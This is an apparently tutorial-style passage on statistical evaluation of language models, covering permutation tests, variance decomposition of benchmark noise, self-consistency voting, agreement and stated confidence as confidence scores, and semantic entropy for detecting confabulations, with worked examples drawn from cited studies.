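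When a permutation test has too many possible shuffles to list, researchers use a random selection of them and count the original arrangement as one more. With B random shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1), according to *Open CDLM* (2026), so 99 shuffles can't give a p-value under 0.01. The test also assumes independent samples, and copying a file of answers violates that assumption because it doubles the sample count without adding evidence.

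Comparing longer answers requires a measure of how different two batches of text are. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and score the similarity of each pair. They then measure how much the similarities within the original batch differ from those between the two batches, and shuffle the answers to see what distance chance would produce. In one experiment, they asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. With GPT-4, the four medical roles gave distances of 0.20 to 0.25, none of them significant. The distance was significant for "comedian" (0.32) but not for "child" (0.27). Without the comparison to chance, a reader could mistake a distance of 0.25 for an effect of the instruction.

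The experiment covered nine models and eight roles, or 72 tests. At the 5% level, chance alone would make three or four of them significant. Eighteen were, so some of the effects are probably real, but the p-values don't show which. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which guards against false alarms but requires more samples to detect a given effect.

The choice of measure determines what a test can detect. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models run them unaltered. Checking for identical texts works poorly because long answers almost never repeat, so they compared texts position by position. With about ten samples for each of 25 prompts and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting alterations such as compressing the model. In summer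 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services, while false alarms alone would account for one or two.

Two answer distributions can differ even when the test result is not significant, because the batches may be too small or the measure may not capture the relevant difference. A significant difference can still be small, since even a trivial difference will be significant with enough samples.

### Splitting variance between and within models

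When several models answer a yes-or-no question, disagreement in the pooled answers can come from sampling noise or from differences between the models. If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, the variance of one answer sampled from a randomly chosen model is the sum of two parts. Model m answers yes with probability pₘ, so its own answers have variance pₘ(1 − pₘ). The average of this variance over the models is the *within-model* part, and the variance of the pₘ is the *between-model* part.

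The within-model and between-model parts add up to the total variance. The within-model part is the average of pₘ minus the average of pₘ². The between-model part is the average of pₘ² minus p̄², where p̄ is the average of pₘ. Adding them cancels the average of pₘ² and leaves p̄ − p̄² = p̄(1 − p̄), which is the variance of the pooled answers.

| Chance of yes in three models | Within-model part | Between-model part | Total |
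|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Half the pooled answers are yes in both rows, so the pool alone can't distinguish them. In the first row, the between-model part of the variance is (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²)/3 = 0.107, or 43% of the total. Knowing which model gave an answer therefore helps predict the answer in the first row but not in the second.

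These are true probabilities. Estimates from samples make the between-model part too large, because even identical models' observed shares differ by chance. With two samples from each model in the second row, the estimated between-model part would average 0.083, almost as much as the real difference in the first row. For M models and K samples from each, the excess is on average (1 − 1/M)/K times the within-model part. Researchers can estimate this excess and subtract it.

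Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, separated sampling noise from other causes of variation in real models. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 samples for each combination. In the number of ideas per response, differences between models explained 51% of the variance, repeated sampling 34% and the prompt 4%. In originality, models explained 41%, prompts 36% and repeated sampling 11%. The rest came from prompts that affected some models more than others. Sampling's low share in originality is partly due to the scoring, which averaged over all the ideas in a response, nearly 50 on average. Single ideas would vary more. With only one sample per combination, they could not have separated sampling from the other causes.

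### Prediction noise and data noise

The same split applies to test scores, with questions in place of models. The within-question part is Wang's prediction noise. The between-question part is data noise, the variance in the model's chance of answering correctly from one question to another. A longer test reduces both, while having the model answer each question K times divides only the prediction noise by K.

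Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question reduces the total variance by a third, four answers reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise. On true-or-false questions with one-token answers, a model with a 70% chance of being right becomes always right, and one with a 30% chance becomes always wrong. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance stays at 1/4. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature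 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was similar.

Comparing two models on the same questions helps more. Suppose one model solves 260 of 500 problems and another solves 240. If they were tested on different problems, the gap of four percentage points would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it could easily be chance. If they were tested on the same problems, only the problems that exactly one model solved affect the comparison. If there are 60 of these, split 40 to 20, the gap of 20 is 2.6 times its standard error of √60. If there are 240, split 130 to 110, the same gap is only 1.3 times its standard error. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that the same problems are hard for both models, which Wang found is mostly true of models with similar accuracy.

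Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answers once, the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p)/N, where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions. This is about half the variance expected if the two models answered separate sets of questions. In these paired comparisons, the noise from sampling answers (prediction noise) usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions (data noise). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth for two versions of one model in training, tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems.

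Averaging repeated answers to each question is worthwhile, especially when the models are also compared question by question. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions, two models that solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant if neither method is used. Either method alone reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

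Prediction noise can be large for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. According to a calculation cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a real gain of two points takes about nine runs, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

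Many papers still report a single run, or too few to support a conclusion. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested agents that build web applications. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each model's score varied by about 0.025 from run to run. The paper rightly treats the gap as noise, and adds that three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation and don't capture the variation from the choice of the 32 applications. The same runs give a more precise estimate of noise when it is calculated from results on individual questions instead of overall scores. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer, the estimate of prediction noise from individual results had a variance about 500 times smaller than the estimate from the five overall scores.

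Averaging measures how often a single sampled answer is right, which is not always what matters. Wang gives the example of two models, one that is right 60% of the time on every question and another that is right 90%. Chance could not explain that gap on a long test. But if each model answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, both are almost always right and the gap disappears.

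## Self-consistency as a vote and as a measure of confidence

In *self-consistency*, a model answers a question several times and submits its most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei et al., 2022) introduced the method to get more right answers from a model without further training. The share of samples that give the most common answer also serves as a confidence score. The method can succeed at choosing answers while failing at scoring confidence, or the reverse.

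### Sampling, discarding and counting

The method builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has three steps:

1. Give the model the question, along with a few worked examples that show reasoning as well as answers.
2. Sample many complete responses at a temperature above zero.
3. Discard the reasoning, take the final answer from each response, and return the answer that occurs most often.

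One of the test questions is how far Henry travels between his two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, if the first stop is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled response calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. The vote counts both responses for 25, although they reach it by different reasoning.

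Counting final answers across sampled responses estimates the model's answer distribution. Greedy decoding follows only one chain of reasoning, which may not end in the most probable answer.

Wang and colleagues took 40 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. It raised a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%, but the much weaker UL2 only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain.

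Those gains are smaller with newer models, which leave less room for improvement. The three reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested averaged 94.1% on GSM8K with one answer and 94.8% with a vote among eight. Voting helped more on harder problems, raising their average on the AIME competition from 81.3% to 86.8%. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also found that gains level off early with modern models, and that accuracy sometimes falls with many samples.

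### When the most common answer is right

As the number of samples grows, the observed shares approach the model's answer distribution, so the vote settles on the most probable answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote's chance of being right on a question tends to 1 if the model's most probable answer is correct, and to 0 if it is not. The correct answer needs only a larger share than each wrong answer, not a majority.

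Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. On the first, six wrong answers have probability 0.1 each. On the second, one wrong answer has probability 0.5 and another has 0.1. The table gives the chance that a vote is right, with ties broken at random, and the average accuracy on a test split equally between the two kinds of question.

| Samples | Scattered errors | One popular error | Half of each |
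|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 39% | 49% |
| 10 | 76% | 37% | 57% |
| 40 | 99% | 25% | 62% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 7% | 53% |

The average rises and then falls towards 50% because the vote settles quickly on the question with scattered errors and slowly on the one with a close rival. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this rise and fall in real tests and attributed it to the same mix of easy and hard questions.

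*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives bounds on how fast a vote settles on the most common answer as samples are added. If the correct answer has probability p and some wrong answer has a higher probability q, the chance that a vote of N samples is right is at most e^(−N(√q − √p)²). With p = 0.4 and q = 0.5, this bound is 0.4% at 1,000 samples, and the actual chance is about a tenth of that. If the correct answer is the most common, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most the sum of the same expression over all the wrong answers, with q as the probability of each. If the correct answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, the sum is 6e^(−0.1N), which is less than 0.03% at 100 samples.

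Real models show both patterns. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples from a small Llama model for each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The vote was right 45% of the time and improved little after 64 samples. The model gave the correct answer in more than half its samples on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where the correct answer won without a majority because the errors were scattered. At least one sample was right on 88% of the problems, so a perfect checker could have found the correct answer to many problems that the vote got wrong.

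Voting may bring no gain when models answer without reasoning first. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 13 models to put the answer before any explanation, although two reasoned first anyway. On GSM8K questions, single answers were right 34.3% of the time on average, and votes over five answers were right 34.1% of the time. The answers varied, since at least one of thirty answers was right on 54.4% of the questions, but any gains from voting on some questions were offset by losses on others. Treating samples as independent draws from each question's answer distribution predicted vote accuracy to within half a percentage point on average.

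A higher average can hide many questions on which voting hurts. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. The vote was wrong on about 63% of questions, and on most of those a single sample would have had some chance of being right. Voting lost those chances but made a right answer nearly certain on other questions, so the average still rose.

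Small batches add estimation error. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined votes of five samples from small models and found that in 80–90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two votes. In 42–67% of the harmful cases, depending on the model and test, the correct answer was among the five samples but lost the vote. More samples would correct the result only on questions where the correct answer is the one the model is most likely to give.

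### Agreement as a confidence score

The share of samples that give the most common answer is a poor measure of confidence for the two example questions. With many samples, the most common answer is right on the question with scattered errors, where its share is 0.4, and wrong on the other, where its share is 0.5, so ranking by share puts the wrong answer above the right one. The share is useful only if right answers usually have larger shares than wrong ones.

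Wang and colleagues expected agreement among sampled answers to track accuracy, because different lines of sound reasoning should reach the same answer, while mistakes can produce many different ones. They found that agreement on GSM8K was strongly correlated with accuracy, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model's answer is unreliable. The argument suits arithmetic, where many wrong numbers are possible. It is weaker for multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong options, and weaker still for yes-or-no questions, where all wrong answers are the same.

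Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the assumption on eight datasets. The tasks were answering questions, summarising articles, and translating questions into SQL, a language for searching databases. For each item they sampled 30 answers and measured how similar each pair was, usually by how many words they shared. They then tested three versions of the hypothesis:

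- A correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than a wrong answer is.
- Correct answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- A correct answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Someone who doesn't know which answers are correct can use only the last version. On average, all three versions held on every dataset, and the version comparing each answer with the correct ones held most strongly. The researchers also divided each dataset into groups of questions and ran a significance test on each group. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, groups needed five or six questions each before 60% of the groups passed the test for the last version. The hypothesis therefore describes a tendency that often doesn't show clearly on a single question.

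The evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Thirty answers form 435 pairs, but each answer appears in 29 of them, so treating the pairs as independent makes the p-values too small. For questions and summaries, the researchers counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, which makes correct answers somewhat similar to each other by definition. The hypothesis also held for SQL, where this problem doesn't arise because a query was correct if it returned the right data.

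They also sampled at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5 and found that mixing temperatures strengthened the pattern. A high temperature can make an answer more unusual and more likely to be wrong, so temperature may account for some of the relationship. On two of the SQL datasets, the hypothesis held less well for a model with extra training on such queries. Xiao and colleagues suggest this training may have made the model's wrong answers less varied.

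Even so, average similarity worked fairly well as a confidence score. Its AUROC was up to 0.85 on questions about a given passage, 0.80 on trivia and 0.76 on one of the SQL datasets. The average probability of the tokens in an answer gave 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62.

### Why counting beats the probability of the final token

After a chain of reasoning, the probability a model assigns to its answer carries little information about which sample to trust, so it is a poor substitute for drawing 40 samples. Bahuguna compared the probability of the option that Qwen2.5-7B chose with that of the next best option. In samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the median difference in log probability was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of roughly 700 million to one. The reasoning has practically settled the answer by the time the model gives it, even when other samples reach a different one.

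Across different questions, large differences of this kind were somewhat more common in correct samples than in wrong ones, but Bahuguna found no clear relationship among samples for the same question. This fits an older result from Wang and colleagues, in which weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of the whole response gave PaLM 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, against 74.4% with equal votes. The useful variation is between chains of reasoning, so a single chain doesn't reveal it.

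How well agreement predicts errors varies a good deal. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, used the entropy of five answers to predict errors on 130 prompts. The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.51 to 0.77) because the model made few errors. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, found values from 0.61 to 0.85 and call agreement "graded evidence, not certification".

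High agreement can also coexist with low accuracy. When Bahuguna grouped the GPQA questions by agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time in Qwen's highest-agreement group. In Llama-3-8B's highest-agreement group it was right 28.6% of the time, which was worse than in that model's lowest-agreement group. Bahuguna does not settle why. On some of these questions, every sample may have given the same wrong answer.

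### The model's stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence takes less compute than sampling several answers and measuring their agreement. Del and colleagues compared the two methods in three open reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Of their 17 tasks, three were in mathematics, eight in other sciences and six in the humanities, law and business. For each question they drew ten responses, each with an answer and a stated confidence out of 100, and then repeatedly picked two, five or eight of these to see how the scores improved with more samples.

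Their stated-confidence score is the average confidence stated in the samples that gave the most common answer. The combined score is the unweighted average of this score and the agreement share, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows each score's AUROC.

| Subject | Score | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
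| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Other sciences | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Other sciences | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
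| Humanities | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

Agreement needs at least two samples, and it performs worse than stated confidence in all three subjects. Combining both signals from two samples works better than either signal alone from eight. This is probably because two samples can only agree or disagree, which sorts the questions into two large groups, and stated confidence then ranks the questions within each group. Del and colleagues found that the two rankings had the least in common when there were few samples and when the subject was mathematics, which is also where combining them helped most. The exact weights given to the two signals hardly mattered.

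The averages for mathematics make agreement look closer to stated confidence than it usually was, because they give equal weight to three tasks, one of which is a set of 60 AIME problems. With eight samples, agreement scored 0.900 on AIME and stated confidence scored 0.817. On the other two tasks, which have more than 1,300 questions each, agreement averaged about 0.74 and stated confidence 0.81. The AIME figures are also uncertain because gpt-oss-20b's eight-sample vote was right 98.2% of the time, so that model's AUROC depends on about one wrong answer.

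Agreement did better than stated confidence on only four of the 17 tasks. Besides AIME, these were law, where agreement scored 0.668 against 0.594, and physics and engineering, where the difference was less than 0.01.

A model's stated confidence depends on how one asks for it. Del and colleagues compared six ways of asking, some of which had the model reread its reasoning and judge it. In mathematics, the AUROC ranged from 0.676 to 0.738, and no method was best in every subject. These figures do not measure whether stated confidence is calibrated.

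### When one sample already contains many attempts

Agreement between samples may be less informative in reasoning models because they deliberate at length before answering. Del and colleagues point out that such a model can consider and reject many solutions within a single sample. Some of the variation that would appear between a quicker model's samples is therefore resolved before the model answers.

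Suppose, as an extreme case, that each long sample worked like a vote among 1,000 quick attempts. Almost every long sample would then give the correct answer on the question with scattered errors and the same wrong answer on the question with one popular error. Agreement would be close to 1 on both questions, so we could no longer use it to tell them apart.

To test the idea, Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions. For the same total number of tokens, agreement was a much weaker guide at high effort, while stated confidence remained strong. This fits their account, but there are other possible explanations. Low-effort samples are shorter, so the same number of tokens yields more of them, and agreement becomes a better guide with more samples. Longer reasoning should also correct some of the easier mistakes, so the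 errors that remain to be detected are different and probably harder.

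## Semantic entropy and the grouping of answers by meaning

Counting votes works when answers match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters do, but a model that answers in sentences may word the same answer differently every time. To keep paraphrases from counting as disagreement, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group answers by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, which they call *semantic entropy*. If a model writes "France's capital is Paris" half the time and "Paris is France's capital" the other half, the entropy over wordings is 0.69 nats, but the semantic entropy is zero because both sentences mean the same thing.

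### Testing whether two answers mean the same

Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as the same if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "She was born in Paris" entails "she was born in France", but not the reverse, so these answers differ in meaning. A smaller language model, Microsoft's DeBERTa-large, judges this by labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The software first attaches the question to each answer, because "Paris" on its own makes no claim.

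The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing group, in both directions. If both directions give "entailment", the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
4. Add up the probability of each group, and compute the entropy of the groups.

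Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and never uses the same words twice.

| Meaning | Wordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra"; "It's Canberra"; "The capital is Canberra"; "Canberra is the capital"; "Australia's capital is Canberra"; "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 0.6 |
| Sydney | "Sydney"; "It's Sydney"; "The capital is Sydney" | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne is the capital" | 0.1 |

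If each wording counts as one tenth, the entropy over wordings is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the most that ten samples can give. The entropy over meanings is 0.90 nats, as in the running example. The other 1.40 nats is the average entropy of the wordings within each group, or 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.3 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln 1. Grouping splits the total into a part for meaning and a part for phrasing, and discards the part for phrasing. Some papers, such as *HalluScan* (2026), then divide the entropy over meanings by the maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here is 0.39.

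### The formulas

The probability of a meaning C, given a prompt x, is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts s that express it. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

P(C | x) = Σ P(s | x), over every text s in C

SE(x) = −Σ P(C | x) ln P(C | x), over every meaning C

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats. The first two answers have the same meaning, so grouping them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats.

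Researchers have to estimate these sums from samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give two ways to do it. The simpler one needs only the answers, and uses each group's share of the samples:

P(C | x) ≈ (number of samples in C) / (number of samples)

They call the result *discrete* semantic entropy, and the Canberra example uses it. The other estimate uses the token probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each group, then divides each sum by the total for all groups so that the results sum to one.

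In the second estimate, multiplying token probabilities makes long answers look improbable merely because they are long, so Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, then scores 0.9 rather than 0.66. They concede that this adjustment has little theoretical justification. The adjustment also makes the final division essential, because two wordings that score 0.9 and 0.8 would otherwise give their shared meaning a "probability" of 1.7.

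The 2023 paper estimated semantic entropy differently, by averaging −ln P(C | x) over the groups with equal weight. This gives rare meanings too much weight, although Kuhn and colleagues call the estimate unbiased. With exact probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives 1.34 nats, above the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. The 2024 version avoids the problem by weighting each group by its probability.

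The gain from grouping was modest at first. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Meta's 30-billion-parameter OPT model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for length-adjusted entropy over wordings. The model's answers had an average of 3.89 different meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

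### Confabulations and the *Nature* study

In their larger study, published in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only *confabulations*. These are fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D".

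They excluded systematic errors from the claim: mistakes a model repeats because it learned them from faulty data, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and consistent failures of reasoning. Such errors can leave every sample in one group, with an entropy of zero. Later descriptions of confabulation sometimes include a cause. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as answering without sufficient knowledge. Answers that vary between samples do not establish this cause on their own, since an ambiguous question can also produce them.

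The study covered six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic. Each pairing of model and question set used 400 test questions. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. For each question, the model gave one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked against a reference answer, and ten at temperature 1 to calculate the entropy. GPT-3.5 judged whether those ten answers entailed one another.

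| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| The model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

The discrete version did about as well as the full one, so the method also works on models whose token probabilities are unavailable. Grouping made a bigger difference here than in 2023, probably because these answers were whole sentences, which can be paraphrased in more ways.

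The AUROC of 0.790 counts every wrong answer, including the systematic errors that the method does not target, so Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. By a rough calculation, if semantic entropy ranked confabulations perfectly and did no better than guessing on other errors, a score of 0.790 would mean that 42% of the errors were not confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations are a principal kind of error, because semantic entropy beat the trained classifier, which can detect the other kinds too. That argument concerns models from 2023, and the proportion may be quite different now.

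### Answers with many claims

Two paragraphs rarely entail each other, even when they agree on the facts. Regenerating a paragraph sentence by sentence does not help much, since a new version may discuss a person's family where the old one discussed their profession. For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues test one claim at a time:

1. A language model splits the text into separate claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
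3. The original model answers each question three more times.
4. The software computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the six questions.

They tried this on 150 claims from biographies GPT-4 had written of 21 people, checked them by hand and found 45 false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, or asking it the same thing after showing it the alternative answers. The second method was slightly better than semantic entropy only once a user discarded more than the most doubtful fifth of the claims. Most of the procedure's mistakes came from poorly targeted questions.

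### Where one meaning ends and another begins

Grouping answers by mutual entailment can separate answers that differ only in how much detail they give. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The right grouping depends on why someone asks the question. Someone writing a history of British television might need the day, but most people would not.

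For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" together, but it can also make the entropy depend on the order of the answers. For example, "in Europe" matches both "in Paris" and "in Rome", which do not match each other. If "in Paris" comes first and "in Europe" second, "in Rome" ends up in a separate group, and the entropy of the three answers is 0.64 nats. If "in Europe" comes first, all three share a group and the entropy is zero.

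If the entailment model never made mistakes, the order of the answers would not affect the groups formed under the strict rule. Because it does make mistakes, Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that order can affect their groups too, although they rarely saw it matter. *HEDGE* (2025), a detector for models that answer questions about images, merges all answers linked by a chain of matches. The order then makes no difference, but a single false match can join two large groups.

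### Errors of the entailment model

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of DeBERTa's judgements by hand on each of two question sets, and found that 93% were correct on one and about 95% on the other. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 61% at temperature 1.5, because many of the answers were nonsensical. Semantic entropy worked best at temperature 0.5, which was high enough for the answers to vary but low enough for DeBERTa to group them by meaning.

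Small grouping mistakes can change the score a lot. If ten answers all mean the same thing and the software puts one of them in a separate group, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33 nats. If it puts each answer in its own group, the entropy is 2.30 nats.

Something close to the second case happened in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026). Nearly all the samples correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia, but several added invented details, such as statistics or the wrong region. A short answer does not entail a longer one's extra claims, so the answers were grouped separately and the score rose to near its maximum. The high score reflected real confabulation in the details but was misleading about the capital. Extracting the short answer from each sample before grouping fixed this.

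The same paper found that placing each answer in a "Question: … Answer: …" template made a general-purpose entailment model miss matches between nearly identical answers. Kuhn and colleagues had good reason to include the question, but the entailment model had not been trained for text in that format. Such implementation details can change the results and often go unnoticed. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still uses the DeBERTa model that Kuhn and colleagues chose. In some runs it cuts each pair of answers to 100 tokens in total, so differences after the cut cannot affect the grouping.

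Testing every pair among ten answers takes 90 runs of the entailment model, two for each of the 45 pairs, and the number grows with the square of the sample count. Comparing each answer with only one member of each group reduces this. With the answers in the order of the table above, the Canberra example needs 12 pairs instead of 45. *HEDGE* also includes a method that takes less compute. It converts each answer into an embedding once and groups answers whose embeddings are similar enough. This method requires choosing a similarity threshold instead of testing entailment, and two dates that differ in one digit may have very similar embeddings.

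### Getting more out of few samples

Sampling answers usually takes more compute than grouping them, so researchers would like to use fewer samples. As with any entropy, estimates from small batches are too low on average, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms this for the discrete version. The paper corrects for this by estimating how many meanings the model could produce, including those that the batch missed. It relies partly on the Good–Turing estimate, KN/(N − n₁), where K is the number of meanings seen, N the number of samples and n₁ the number of meanings seen only once. The Canberra example gives 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3 meanings. The corrected entropy was more accurate and better at detecting wrong answers. Two estimates of the number of meanings, used alone, also outperformed many scores that were more complex. When every sample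 falls in one group, however, the Good–Turing estimate is one meaning, and the entropy stays at zero.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) treats the true probabilities of the meanings as unknown and updates a prior over them as samples arrive. If three meanings are possible and every set of probabilities for them is equally likely before sampling, two identical answers give an expected entropy of 0.78 nats and ten give 0.47. The discrete formula gives zero in both cases. A split of six, three and one gives 0.91, close to the discrete formula's 0.90.

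Token probabilities improve the estimate of semantic entropy and make even a single sample useful. If one sampled text has a probability of 0.95, its meaning must have at least that probability, so with three possible meanings the entropy cannot exceed 0.23 nats. The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training prompts to estimate how it varies.

The method can also continue sampling until the estimate is precise enough, which gives harder prompts more samples. On average, it matched the detection quality of the earlier estimators with 59% of their samples. The advantage was largest with very few samples. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, its AUROC was 0.768 with two samples per question, compared with 0.699 for the discrete version, and 0.792 with five samples, compared with 0.775.

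*Anchor and Check* (2026) found that, for three models, semantic entropy from ten samples was no better than from five. It first grouped short answers only when their text matched, so paraphrases might have explained the result, but the pattern remained when it grouped answers by entailment instead. It also notes that a single wrong merge can change the sizes of several groups at once.

In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) replace random sampling with *beam search*, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. When they sampled ten short answers at random, 30–50% repeated an earlier one. Repeats are useful for estimating probabilities by counting, but they are redundant when the software can read the probabilities from the model. Beam search gives ten different answers, each with its probability, without the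 randomness of sampling.

However, beam search ignores any answer outside its list. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that with M answers it still has a smaller expected error than random sampling if the list holds more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the total probability, which is 84% for ten answers. Only 23% of the TriviaQA questions they examined met this condition, but the condition is stricter than necessary, and beam search improved their scores more widely than the 23% would suggest. The advantage became negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more.

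### Degrees of similarity instead of groups

Another repair is to avoid sorting answers into groups at all. Fadeeva and colleagues use a score called *dissimilarity*, which compares the answer under test with each alternative:

U = Σ wᵢ (1 − sᵢ)

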